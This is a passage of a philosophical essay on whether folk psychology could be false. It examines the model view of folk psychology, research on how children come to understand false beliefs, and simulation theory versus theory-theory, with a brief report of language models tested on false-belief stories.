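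The comparison is useful but limited, because readers of the manual already know what "demon" means, while a routine in the brain contains no English words. The routine may have a component that becomes active when Anna hears a knock and affects what the neighbour expects her to do next. The two sides disagree about whether this component stands for a belief or only for a pattern in Anna's behaviour. Eliminativists need an account of what the parts of the routine represent before they can claim that its rules presuppose something false.

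The argument about networks also seems weak where several translations are equally good. An unmarked thermometer could be marked in either Celsius or Fahrenheit, but a faulty one would be wrong on both scales. Similarly, if every good translation of the neighbour's network implied that people have inner states they actually lack, the network would be wrong whichever translation we chose. Stich and Ravenscroft have a stronger case if there is no good translation at all.

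Even then, a representation can be wrong without containing sentences. Shannon Spaulding argues in *Model Theory* that we understand other people by building simplified profiles of their minds, which we may be unable to describe in detail. We use sketchier profiles when speed matters more than accuracy, and base them on stereotypes if the other person seems to belong to a different group. If the neighbour took Anna for a typical busybody, his profile of her could be badly wrong even if he never put it into words.

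Mistakes like this are not enough to establish eliminativism, because the neighbour could correct his profile of Anna and still credit her with beliefs. A closer comparison is with old sea charts that showed islands that never existed, which mapmakers eventually removed. A profile that includes beliefs could be wrong in the same way, if nothing in Anna corresponded to them. But weather maps also show lines joining places of equal air pressure, and the absence of visible lines in the sky is no reason to remove them. To decide whether beliefs are more like the islands or the lines, we need to know how the people who use the profile mean it to correspond to Anna.

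An eliminativist might try to avoid these questions by pointing out that mindreading produces claims. "Anna thinks someone is knocking" is a claim whether the neighbour reached it using a theory, a routine or a network, and eliminativists can call it false without saying anything about his brain. But they must then say what would make it true. Stich and Ravenscroft mention the possibility that tacit principles, rather than the platitudes, give "belief" its meaning. If the neighbour has no such principles, something else must give the word its meaning, and the platitudes are the obvious candidate.

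### Folk psychology as a model

Philosophers usually assume that a theory consists of general claims about the world, but scientists often work with models instead. Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, suggests that everyday understanding of people is more like working with a model. One of his examples is the one-locus model from evolutionary biology, in which members of an imaginary population differ in a single gene. The biologist decides how well each variant survives and reproduces, and works out how common it will become. The biologist makes no claim about a real population until they choose one and decide in what respects the model is supposed to resemble it.

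Godfrey-Smith calls this last decision a construal. Two biologists can apply the same model to the same moths, one treating it only as a way to predict their numbers and the other as an accurate description of what is going on. In the everyday case, the model consists of perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions, and the ways they typically affect one another. The neighbour uses these elements to build a profile of Anna in which she heard a noise, thinks someone is knocking and wants to know who it is. He can predict what she will do without considering whether the belief in his profile stands for a separate item in her brain.

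Some positions fall between Dennett's light-duty view of belief talk and Fodor's heavy-duty one. On Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's, for example, folk psychology makes fairly weak claims about the causes inside people's heads. Godfrey-Smith thinks none of these views is right, because they describe different construals of one model. Folk psychology itself, he says, is committed to nothing. According to the abstract of *Folk Psychology as a Model*, his analysis dissolves the eliminativism debate of the 1980s.

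But his own examples suggest that part of the debate survives. He contrasts a driver, who only wants to predict whether the man in the next car will turn left, with a court that has to decide whether a man feared for his life when he fired a fatal shot. The court is trying to find out what was going on inside the defendant, so its findings would be false if neuroscientists discovered that people have no inner states of the kind it is looking for. The driver could carry on as before. Eliminativism could then be true of belief as courts understand it but irrelevant to belief as drivers understand it.

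People also make general claims about minds, such as that someone who wants a beer will typically order one. Godfrey-Smith has to account for these claims, and he could treat them as descriptions of the model. An economist who says that consumers buy less when prices rise may be describing the consumers in her model, leaving open how closely real shoppers resemble them. This is plausible for economists, who know they are using a model, but less plausible for the neighbour, who would say he was talking about people.

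Godfrey-Smith accepts that many everyday remarks about what people believe have no definite truth conditions, because the speakers have not settled on a construal. Daniel Stoljar replied that people could put such remarks to many uses even if their meaning were definite. Godfrey-Smith grants this but thinks his account fits better with how easily people change their standards. He recalls a conference discussion of the demanding standards of rationality that anyone with beliefs has to meet. Jackson then began a question by saying that some animals obviously have beliefs, and many in the audience seemed to adjust without feeling that they had contradicted themselves.

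The anecdote supports Godfrey-Smith a little, but his view has a drawback. If the neighbour's casual remark that Anna thinks someone is knocking has no definite truth conditions, nobody can call it plainly true, even though eliminativists can't call it false. Lycan's reply to eliminativism depends on it being plainly true that Granny wants a beer, so a defender of belief who adopts Godfrey-Smith's account may have to give up that reply.

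Heidi Maibom had proposed a similar view in 2003 for a different reason. She argued that people cannot state good generalisations about the mind because their knowledge does not consist of generalisations. They know how to use a model, and this can be ordinary knowledge even if they are bad at describing it. Godfrey-Smith agrees that this removes one argument for tacit knowledge, but notes that tacit knowledge may still be involved. He also allows that people may work out parts of a profile by simulation. Ravenscroft classifies the model view as a special case of theory-theory. This seems right as a description of what mindreaders do, but eliminativists cannot use such a theory in their argument unless someone supplies a construal.

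Godfrey-Smith also rejects the question of whether cognitive science will vindicate folk psychology or undermine it. Scientists often keep some parts of an old model and drop others. Kim Sterelny's work on the evolution of desire, for example, keeps the contrast between states that register how things are and states that represent what an animal wants, but little else from the everyday concept of desire. Godfrey-Smith thinks that whether scientists keep using the old words in such a case is largely a practical matter. That is reasonable when the new model keeps something of the old one, but a mature science that dropped even the contrast between information and goals would have little reason to keep the words "belief" and "desire". People might still find the everyday model useful for predicting what Anna will do, just as sailors can navigate by imagining that the stars are fixed to a sphere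 around the Earth.

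## Do children acquire mindreading the way scientists acquire a theory?

Nobody taught Anna's neighbour a theory of the mind, so if he has a tacit one, he got it some other way. The psychologists Alison Gopnik, Henry Wellman and Andrew Meltzoff think he worked it out as a small child, using much the same methods as scientists. Alan Leslie, Simon Baron-Cohen and Peter Carruthers think he inherited most of it. Cecilia Heyes thinks he learned it from other people, much as he learned to read.

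On the child-as-scientist view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, children begin with a simple theory of the mind and revise it by watching people, experimenting and learning from others. Most add the idea of a false belief at around age four. The view predicts that children will go through regular stages, because each theory grows out of the one before. They should also keep a theory for a while after the evidence goes against it, as scientists do. Children with different evidence might go through the stages at different ages, or even in a different order.

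Leslie, Baron-Cohen and Carruthers instead propose that mindreading depends on a module, a mental device that does one job and uses little of what the person knows about other things. They think humans inherit concepts such as belief and desire, and that experience only triggers and tunes the device that applies them. On their view, a three-year-old may understand false beliefs but lack the memory, self-control or language to show it. If so, a simple enough test should reveal the same understanding in infants.

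Heyes agrees that adults have a specialised device for mindreading, but she argues that they acquire it through culture. Writing is too recent for anyone to inherit a device for reading print, yet years of teaching produce one. If mindreading is similar, it should depend heavily on conversation and vary more between cultures than an inherited ability would.

Many findings fit more than one of these accounts, because children who learn the way scientists do can also learn from what adults tell them, and an inherited module may need a good deal of tuning.

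### The change at about four

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate from one cupboard to another while he is out. The children had to show where Maxi would look for it when he came back. None of the children aged three to four got this right, but 57% of those aged four to six did, and 86% of those aged six to nine. In a similar story, Sally leaves a marble in her basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Three-year-olds typically expect Sally to go to the box. *Three-year-olds’ theories of mind in actions and words* explains that children would predict this if they considered only what Sally wants and where the marble really is.

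Young children make a similar mistake about themselves. In a study published in 1988, Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a sweet box with pencils in it, then asked what they had thought was in the box before they saw inside. Many three-year-olds said pencils. Gopnik concluded, as Sellars had argued, that children do not learn what beliefs are by noticing their own. If they did, they should find their own false beliefs easier to recognise than Maxi's. But the children had to report a past belief, and they might have noticed it at the time and then forgotten it.

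In 2001 Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined the results of 178 studies, covering 591 conditions. Children younger than about three and a half did worse than chance, and those over four did better than chance. Presenting the move as a trick on the character helped, but no such change brought the youngest children above chance. Children also start to pass several quite different-looking tasks at about the same age, according to *Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive false belief task*. These results are good evidence that something general changes at around four, and a new concept of belief would explain the change.

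Module theorists offer another explanation. In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the ‘Real Deal’?* (2016), Wang and Leslie argue that people start by assuming that others share their beliefs. This is a sensible first guess because most everyday beliefs are true, but a child who cannot override it will wrongly predict where Maxi will look. Wang and Leslie found the same bias when they tracked where preschoolers and adults looked during tasks without any questions. Since adults have the concept of belief, the bias alone doesn't show that three-year-olds lack it. But we still need to explain why children get better at overriding the bias, and why they do so at about the same time on so many tasks.

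### Stages, evidence and revision

Wellman and David Liu published a scale of five tasks in 2004. The children they tested usually understood first that two people can want different things, and then that two people can have different opinions about something when the child does not know who is right. Next they understood that someone who has not looked in a box does not know what it contains, and then that someone can have a false belief about its contents. They understood last that people can hide what they feel.

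Later studies found a different order in China and Iran, where children tended to understand ignorance before differences of opinion. Wellman and his colleagues suggested that parents there talk more about acquiring knowledge and less about everyone having their own opinion. If children learn as scientists do, we would expect different evidence to lead to this kind of difference. But only two neighbouring steps changed places, and Heyes could explain this just as well by what adults teach. The comparison is still valuable because psychologists have done most of this research in rich Western societies.

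Training studies test more directly whether children respond to evidence. Jennifer Amsterlaw and Wellman reported in 2006 on giving three-year-olds false-belief stories over several weeks. The children predicted what a character would do, saw what happened and tried to explain it. They improved more than children without this practice, but gradually, and some answered correctly one day and incorrectly the next. This fits the prediction that children resist counter-evidence before they revise their theory. But people can also revise things that are not theories, as a baker changes a recipe when the loaves come out flat. Children might similarly be adjusting a routine that contains no claims about minds.

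### Do infants understand false beliefs?

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds seemed to pass a nonverbal version of the test. The infants watched a woman put a toy slice of watermelon in one of two boxes, and in some cases the toy then moved to the other box without her seeing. In those cases, the infants looked longer when she reached for the box that now held the toy than when she reached for the one where she had left it. Psychologists often treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seemed to expect her to act on her false belief.

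This was a problem for the view that children acquire the concept of belief at four. Carruthers, Baillargeon and others concluded that infants already have the concept, and that verbal tasks are hard for reasons other than lacking it. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed instead that people have two systems. The first develops early and works quickly but with limits, tracking something simpler than belief. The second appears at three or four and attributes beliefs. Adults use both.

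The looking times also have explanations that attribute less to infants. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* mentions that infants might predict what the woman will do from a simpler kind of representation. For example, they might have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. This rule refers to what people see and do, not to beliefs that could be false.

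In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra tested where two-year-olds expected someone to reach. The children watched a woman behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. At first, a puppet put a ball in one of the boxes, a light and a sound came on, and the woman reached through the window above the ball. In the test, the puppet moved the ball while she had her back turned and then took it away, so the children could not succeed or fail merely by looking at where the ball really was. Most of the 20 children whose results the researchers analysed looked first at the window above the box where the woman would have thought the ball was.

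Southgate and Csibra later joined a team that repeated this experiment in Copenhagen and Budapest. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds and excluded 70, mostly for inattention. Of the other 90, only 49 looked at the correct window in the last practice trial, where the woman had no false belief and the children only had to work out that she wanted the ball. In the test, 22 of those 49 looked first to the correct side, no better than chance. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the experiment does not reliably get children to predict actions, so it cannot show whether they understand false beliefs. The experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that infants have the concept of belief.

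Other researchers had similar trouble. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy counted 65 published and unpublished attempts to repeat experiments of this general kind, and found that fewer than half fully succeeded. In response, researchers with opposing views, including some whose original findings were in dispute, set up the ManyBabies 2 collaboration. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full report of the collaboration's first experiment, which 47 laboratories ran with 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

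They watched a cartoon in which one animal chases another through a tunnel with two exits, each leading to a box. The animal in front hides in one box and then moves to the other. Its pursuer either sees the move or is away until the move is over, and then enters the tunnel. The pursuer is out of sight for about four seconds, and during that time an eye-tracker or camera recorded which exit the viewers looked at. If they kept track of what the pursuer knew, they should have looked at the exit by the occupied box more often when the pursuer had seen the move. The collaboration chose this contrast between knowledge and ignorance because most researchers think it is easier to track than false belief.

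The adults behaved as predicted. The toddlers expected the pursuer to follow the other animal in the practice trials, but their test results were puzzling. Their first looks were about 2.4 times as likely if the pursuer's knowledge had an effect as if it did not, which is only weak evidence. Their looking times gave stronger evidence of an effect, but in the opposite direction to the prediction, since they favoured the exit by the occupied box more when the pursuer had not seen the move.

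The toddlers may not have been tracking what the pursuer knew, or the cartoon may have been too complicated. The collaboration designed the cartoon to suit later experiments on false belief, and admits that a simpler test of knowledge was possible. The report was still under review in 2025, and the abstract of a revised version, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, leaves both explanations open. At the very least, researchers cannot treat toddlers' anticipatory looks as a reliable sign that they understand false beliefs.

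Results from other methods are harder to dismiss. In *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information* (2019), Jin, Kim and colleagues showed infants a woman who had not seen a ball being moved from a box to a cup. When someone told her "The ball is in the cup!", the infants looked longer if she then reached for the box. They did not look longer if she heard only "The ball and the cup!" A rule that people look where they last saw something cannot explain this, because she never saw the ball in the cup. In *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022), 15-month-olds judged would-be helpers by their intentions, even when a helper's false belief about a toy's location made the help useless.

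But there is also evidence that what infants attribute is not quite belief. Anna can think someone is knocking while her neighbour does not, so anyone who understands belief must keep track of who believes what. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) replaced the person partway through the false-belief test. The 16-month-olds expected the newcomer to act on the first person's belief, although by nine months infants do not make this mistake about goals. Even younger infants may simply adopt another person's view of a scene. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* reports that nine-month-olds' memory of an object's position seemed to follow someone else's false belief, while 18-month-olds did not make this mistake.

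As of 2026, the change at about four is well established, but nobody knows how much infants understand about belief. The evidence is too unreliable to show that they have the adult concept. In *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, Poulin-Dubois (2025) describes understanding as progressing gradually from basic desires to false beliefs, which seems the safest description for now. This progression fits the child-as-scientist view well, though a slowly maturing module could produce much the same sequence.

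### How much do children learn from language?

In 1985 Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Uta Frith reported that 16 of 20 autistic children gave the wrong answer when asked where Sally would look for her marble, whereas 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome gave the right one. They suggested that autistic people lack a specific ability to attribute beliefs, and later module theorists attributed this lack to a damaged module. Many researchers now doubt this explanation, and advocates of neurodiversity object to describing autistic people's ways of thinking as deficits.

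Studies of deaf children gave another reason for doubt. Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal found in 1995 that deaf children whose hearing parents did not sign fluently often failed false-belief tasks well after the usual age. Deaf children whose parents sign fluently generally pass at about the same age as hearing children. Presumably deafness does not damage a mindreading module, so the difference seems to come from how much conversation the children have had.

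Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas went further in 2009 by testing deaf adults in Nicaragua, where a new sign language had developed after schools for deaf children opened in the late 1970s. The first pupils had few signs for mental states. As adults, they did worse than younger signers on false-belief tasks that required very little language. When Pyers and Senghas tested the older group again about two years later, they had learned more signs for mental states and did much better. The groups were small, but more than twenty years of watching and dealing with people had apparently not been enough to teach these adults what most hearing children know at five.

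That is hard to explain if ordinary experience of people is enough to trigger a module, and hard to explain on the child-as-scientist view if children are supposed to work largely alone. Heyes's account explains it best. In a 2003 training study, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg also found that preschoolers did better on false-belief tasks after practising sentences about someone saying something untrue. But such sentences might help children to represent false claims in general, rather than teach them anything about minds.

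Children may partly understand words for belief from an early age. They can't say how "know" differs from "think" until about four or five, but in another of Zimmer's studies, 27-month-olds responded differently to the two words and tended to favour a speaker who claimed to know.

Researchers can use language models to estimate how much of mindreading someone could learn from patterns of words alone. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, on 192 short passages. In one, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, either in front of him or while he is out. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge".

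In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The best models chose the right word 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%; guessing would give 50%. People who read the same passages were correct about 82.7% of the time. Larger models tended to do better, but no model's probabilities fully accounted for the effect of a character's knowledge on people's answers.

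The models did match people in being more likely to attribute a false belief when a passage ended with what David "thinks" than when it ended with where he "looks". People often say someone "thinks" something when they doubt it is true, so a learner could pick up this pattern from how the word is used. Keeping track of what David has seen seems to require more than that kind of learning.

Trott and colleagues' results are consistent, as they say, with the idea that children learn part of mindreading from language, but the comparison between models and children is loose. The models trained on far more words than any child hears, and some may have learned shortcuts that work only on stories of this kind. The sample also left out the most capable commercial models, which might well do better, so 74.5% is not a limit on what models can learn. The results are still some evidence against the claim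 that mindreading must be innate because experience could never teach it.

### What does this mean for eliminativism?

Folk psychology can be false even if children acquire it by revising hypotheses. Many young children reasonably conclude from what they see that the Earth is flat. Children also have similar evidence and help from adults who already use the idea of belief, so the fact that nearly all of them arrive at it doesn't show that folk psychology is true.

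An innate theory can be false too. Natural selection favours expectations that help people survive and reproduce, whether or not they are true. A module that treated other people as having beliefs could be useful simply because it predicted what they would do. Someone who defends the existence of beliefs on the grounds that the concept is innate must therefore show that the theory could not have been so useful unless it was roughly true.

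The false-belief task gives defenders of belief some support, because a child who takes Maxi's belief into account predicts where he will go better than one who considers only his desire and where the chocolate is. Eliminativists can accept this, since they do not deny that Maxi goes to the empty cupboard. But they must grant that the theory children hold at five improves on the one they held at three. They can reply that false theories often improve on earlier ones, as Ptolemy's astronomy did.

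How children acquire folk psychology bears on Churchland's complaint that it has hardly improved since Sophocles. In a science, so long without progress would suggest that something was wrong with the theory. But if folk psychology comes from an inherited module, we should not expect it to improve in 2,500 years, and its stagnation is poor evidence that it is false. The complaint is also weak if the child-as-scientist view is right. Each child starts again with much the same everyday evidence and stops when the theory is good enough for getting on with people, so nobody is trying to improve it as scientists try to improve theirs.

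Whether mindreading is taught or inherited also matters for Churchland's hope that neuroscience will one day replace everyday talk of beliefs. If Heyes is right that it is taught, parents could in principle teach their children a different way of understanding people, just as a country can adopt a new alphabet. If it is an inherited module, this might be impossible, and people would go on seeing one another as having beliefs even if they were convinced that there were none, much as most people still see the sun go down although they know that the Earth turns.

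Eliminativists face a further difficulty if they rely on the child-as-scientist view to show that folk psychology is a theory. Gopnik and Wellman describe children as forming hypotheses, expecting certain results and changing their minds when their expectations turn out to be wrong. These are propositional attitudes, or very close to them. An eliminativist who cites this work must therefore explain how a three-year-old can hold a theory without believing anything.

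## If people understand others by simulating them, can folk psychology be refuted?

Anna's neighbour may predict what she will do without any theory of the mind, by using his own mind, which probably works much like hers. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed in 1986 that people understand one another in this way, and Alvin Goldman developed the idea in 1989. If they are right, eliminativists may have been arguing against a theory that nobody uses.

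Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, compare two ways of predicting how a new plane will fly. An engineer can calculate it from a textbook on aerodynamics, or she can put a model of the plane in a wind tunnel and watch. If she only imagines the wind tunnel test, she has to work out the result from what she knows about planes. Someone who wants to predict a person is better off, because he can always use his own mind as a working model.

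Suppose the neighbour sees a courier knock at Anna's door and wonders what she will do. He starts by pretending to be in her position, believing that someone is knocking and wanting to know who it is. The system he uses for his own decisions processes these pretended states much as it would real ones, and produces a decision to look through the peephole. Normally such a decision would send him to his own door, but in a simulation the system runs off-line, so its decisions do not reach the parts of his brain that control movement. He then attributes the decision to Anna and expects her to look through the peephole. He may be aware only of this expectation.

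He needs a mind enough like Anna's, and the right pretended beliefs and desires to start with. He does not need to know that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. His decisions can conform to that generalisation without his knowing it, just as a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity.

He can also work backwards from behaviour. If a stranger in a restaurant speaks to him in a foreign language, he can try out beliefs and desires until he finds some that would have led him to do the same. The stranger may want to ask him something and believe he speaks only that language, or may want to impress him or make him laugh. Many combinations will fit. Gordon suggests that people choose the one that requires the least pretending, and so assume that others see the world as they do unless their behaviour doesn't fit that assumption.

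### Goldman, Gordon and Heal

Goldman's version is close to the one just described. When the simulation ends, the neighbour has to recognise what kind of state he has reached, for example a decision rather than a hope, and then attribute the same kind of state to Anna. Goldman thinks people recognise their own mental states by a form of introspection. The neighbour therefore reasons from himself to Anna, assuming that she is like him.

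Gordon thinks no such reasoning takes place. On his account, the neighbour imagines being Anna, with whatever adjustments that requires, and then considers what to do about the knock, rather than asking what he himself would do in her position. Chess players report doing something similar when they picture the board from the other side, treat the opponent's pieces as their own and decide on a move.

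Gordon also denies that people have to look inward to find out what they believe. If someone asks Anna whether she believes it is raining, she normally considers whether it is raining, and says that she believes it if the answer is yes. Gordon calls this an ascent routine, because she starts from a question about the weather and ends with a statement about her mind.

Heal is less interested in mental machinery. She thinks the neighbour follows Anna's thoughts by thinking about the same things, which she calls co-cognition. If Anna believes the courier comes only on Tuesdays and sees the courier, the neighbour can work out that it must be Tuesday and expect her to conclude the same. Heal claims only that this works where one thought is "rationally or intelligibly linked" to another. The neighbour could not use co-cognition to predict how a strong drug would affect Anna.

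Heal adds that we can know without experiments that thinking about other people's thoughts usually requires co-cognition. Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, reply with the example of Pam, who belongs to an exotic religion that Jack knows nothing about. Jack learns that Pam believes a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear", and that nothing can now stop it. He can infer that she expects Sam to lose his Clear, although he has no idea what a Clear is. Heal answered that Jack still grasps the logical form of Pam's thoughts. That is true, but if it is enough, co-cognition requires much less than Heal had suggested when she said that someone who knew only about vegetables could hardly follow another person's thoughts about the stock market.

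### Do predictions reproduce the quirks of the predictor's mind?

Some simulation certainly happens. The psychologist Paul Harris pointed out that we predict which sentences other English speakers will call grammatical by reading the sentences and judging for ourselves. It would be odd if we had a second grammar in our heads just for predicting other people's judgements. Similarly, the easiest way to predict someone's answer to an addition problem is to do the addition. But in these cases the predictor actually puts himself in the other person's situation. The neighbour usually can't do this with Anna, so the dispute is about whether his decision-making can run on beliefs and desires he only pretends to have.

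Stich and Nichols proposed a way to test whether people predict others by simulation or by theory. If people use their own minds as models, their predictions should reproduce the mind's quirks, including ones they have never heard of, just as a model in a wind tunnel will show effects that no textbook mentions. If they use a theory, they will predict wrongly whenever the theory leaves out the relevant quirk.

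Their best-known example comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who in 1975 reported selling one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an insurance office. She let some buyers choose a ticket and handed one to the others. The day before the game, she offered to buy the tickets back. Buyers who had not chosen their tickets asked for $1.96 on average, and those who had chosen asked for $8.67. Stich described the set-up to several large classes of students, and almost none of them predicted the difference. Stich and Nichols concluded that the students were relying on a theory that does not cover the effect.

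They gave other examples of results that hardly anyone expects. Shoppers who compared a row of identical garments strongly preferred those on the right, and were annoyed or alarmed when someone suggested that position had influenced them. People who are told after a test that they are good at spotting fake suicide notes tend to go on believing it after the experimenter admits that the results were made up.

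Harris and Goldman objected that the students had probably started from the wrong pretended beliefs. Langer's buyers each knew of only one way of getting a ticket and had owned theirs for days, whereas the students heard about both ways and had to answer within a minute or two. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1995) found this challenge reasonable but doubted that it explained all such errors. They cited a 1973 study by Günter Bierbrauer, based on Stanley Milgram's experiment in which many people obeyed orders to give a stranger what seemed to be severe electric shocks. Bierbrauer had people watch a re-enactment or play the obedient participant themselves, and they still greatly underestimated how far others would obey. This suggests that wrong starting beliefs don't explain every error, though people acting a part may not feel the pressure that Milgram's participants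 felt.

In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues then designed an experiment to meet the objection. They first checked that the effect did not depend on a long delay. Thirty people received a ticket for a $30 lottery, spent about five minutes judging the grammar of sentences and then named a price for selling the ticket back. Those who had chosen from three tickets asked for $6.29 on average, and the others asked for $1.60.

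The researchers then filmed a man going through the same procedure, in two versions that differed only in whether he chose his ticket, and showed each version to a different group. The 38 people who saw him choose predicted on average that he would ask for $7.82, and the 39 who saw him receive a ticket without choosing predicted $9.37. A few predictions were absurdly high. Without those above $15, the averages were $4.62 and $3.47, which differ in the right direction. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could easily be due to chance.

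This was a much fairer test, but it depends on the effect being real. Anton Kühberger and his colleagues reported in 1995 that they failed to reproduce Langer's result reliably. If choosing a ticket usually makes no difference to its price, the students were right to predict no difference, and their answers are not evidence for or against simulation. Nichols and colleagues did find the effect, but with only 15 people in each group.

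The evidence from coffee mugs is stronger. People who have just received a mug typically demand more money for it than other people would accept instead of a mug. In a study published in 1995, George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler let people examine a mug, asked them to imagine owning it, and had them name the lowest price at which they would sell it. Shortly afterwards, they gave the same people a mug and offered to buy it back. People asked for more than they had predicted. They were predicting their own decisions, so a difference between two people's minds cannot explain the error.

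### Heal's reply and what Stich and Nichols conceded

Heal replied that we should not expect simulation to predict any of this. Choosing a lottery ticket gives nobody a reason to think it is worth more, and owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug. Something non-rational affects the price in both cases, and she claims only that simulation can follow rational links.

Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, object that Heal does not say in advance what counts as rational. She allows for short cuts and habits of thought that a logician would criticise. Suppose two travellers reach the airport half an hour late after being held up in the same traffic jam. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 96% of people said that the second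 traveller would be more upset. He probably would be, but he has no better reason to be upset than the first. It is hard to see why his reaction is rational enough to simulate if asking a high price for a lottery ticket one has chosen is not. Stich and Nichols suspect that Heal is calling people's reactions rational just when others can predict them. This is a serious objection unless she can draw the line independently.

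Stich and Nichols prefer a version of her proposal that does not mention rationality. It says that some mental processes may respond to pretended beliefs and desires while others respond only to real ones, and that only experiments can show which are which. They consider this the most plausible simulation theory so far. But it can explain any mistaken prediction after the fact, by saying that the process responsible does not respond to pretence. Theory-theorists can explain any mistake just as easily, by saying that the theory people use is incomplete. Since such mistakes cannot decide between the two accounts, Stich and Nichols recommend studying people whose own decision-making is impaired. If these people can still predict other people's decisions normally, they are probably not using their own decision-making to do it.

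Stich and Nichols also withdrew their earlier claim that a predictor's beliefs about minds cannot affect a simulation, after Heal showed several ways they might. The neighbour might simulate Anna correctly and then reject the result because a friend of hers had told him something else, or he might begin from false ideas about people of her religion. His beliefs might also make him so angry that he reached a decision she would not reach when calm. But Heal doubts that anything like this explains the errors about tickets and mugs.

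### Egocentric errors and hybrid accounts

Other mistakes seem to favour simulation. Someone who simulates another person without adjusting for what that person doesn't know will treat his own knowledge as shared. Gordon says this is why three-year-olds expect Maxi to look for his chocolate where it really is. Stich and Nichols reply that a child with an incomplete theory could make the same mistake, if she knew how beliefs and desires lead to action but assumed that everyone's beliefs match the facts. They also point out that the child is not simply consulting her own mind, since Maxi is the one who wants the chocolate.

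Adults' errors are better evidence. In a 2003 study, Leaf Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. People who had just exercised were more inclined than those about to exercise to think that thirst would trouble the hikers most. An hour at the gym changes people's own thirst, but presumably not what they know about hikers. The mistakes about mugs look similar, because people who did not yet own a mug seem to have valued it as non-owners do. Stich and Nichols used those mistakes against simulation, but the mistakes may instead show that people simulate and cannot fully pretend to be in a state they are not in. Theory-theorists can reply that being thirsty just brings thirst to mind.

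Many researchers now think that people use both methods. As early as 1995, Stich and Nichols allowed that some skills might depend on simulation and others on a tacit theory. In their 1997 paper, they describe a possible combination in which the neighbour simulates Anna's reasoning to work out what else she believes, then uses a theory to predict what she will do. They add that even a predictor who relied entirely on a theory would have to fill in most of Anna's beliefs from his own. For example, he would assume that she knows the president's name, though nobody has told him so. They conclude that "simulation" covers so many different processes that it is pointless to ask which side has won. In later books, Nichols and Stich (2003) and Goldman (2006) defended mixed accounts, though Goldman gives simulation a much larger role.

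### No theory, so no false theory?

Gordon and Goldman argued that simulation would defeat eliminativism. If people predict one another by simulation, they have no theory of beliefs and desires, so there is no theory to be false. Stich and Nichols rejected simulation theory in 1992 but accepted this argument. They enjoyed the irony that folk psychology itself does not exist if simulation theorists are right.

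Ravenscroft persuaded Stich that the argument was hasty. The neighbour may predict Anna's behaviour entirely by simulation, but he still accepts the platitudes about minds, and these could be false even if he never uses them to predict anything. Simulation therefore protects folk psychology from refutation only on the internal reading.

The platitudes can be false even if, as a defender of simulation might say, they merely summarise what people have learned by simulating one another. Goldman thinks that people often predict others from general information of this kind, without running a new simulation each time. On the mixed accounts, part of the mechanism is itself a theory, so eliminativists may have a theory to refute even on the internal reading.

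Simulation theory also weakens an argument for the existence of beliefs. If the neighbour predicted behaviour by using a theory of beliefs and desires, his success would be some evidence that the theory was roughly true. The success of a simulation shows only that two minds are alike. Someone who owns two clocks of the same make, set to the same time, can tell what one shows by looking at the other, whatever is inside them. Simulation theorists say that the neighbour feeds pretended beliefs into his decision-making system, but an eliminativist could describe the same process in other terms. If similar events in the two brains lead to similar behaviour, the neighbour will predict Anna's behaviour correctly even if neither of them has any beliefs.

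### Does simulating someone presuppose that there are beliefs?

At the end of the simulation, the neighbour says that Anna thinks someone is knocking. To say this, he seems to need the concept of belief, and simulation may not explain where he got it. Stich and Nichols suspect that he needs the concept even earlier, because nobody can pretend to believe something without knowing what believing is. But he seems to need it only when he attributes a belief to Anna. A child can pretend that a banana is a telephone without thinking about beliefs, and the neighbour can pretend that someone is knocking in the same way.

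Goldman accepts that simulation "assumes a prior understanding of what state it is" that the neighbour attributes. He thinks people get this understanding by recognising such states in themselves. This gives eliminativists less to attack than a theory would, because if people reliably recognise something in themselves, there must be something there, though it may not be what they take it to be. People recognised Orion long before they found out that its stars lie at very different distances from the Earth and look like a group only from here. What people recognise as a belief might similarly turn out to have no content, or to play no part in causing their behaviour. An eliminativist who follows Sellars will also doubt that anyone could recognise a belief before having the concept.

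Gordon tries to explain how people attribute beliefs without assuming that they already understand mental states. He suggests that "Smith believes that Dewey won the election" means much the same as "Let's do a Smith simulation. Ready? Dewey won the election". (Thomas Dewey lost the 1948 US presidential election.) On this reading, the speaker asserts something about the election within a pretence and attributes no inner state to Smith. Gordon explains first-person reports through ascent routines, in which people answer whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. When Anna says she thinks someone is knocking, she has considered only whether someone is at the door, so she needn't have identified anything in her mind.

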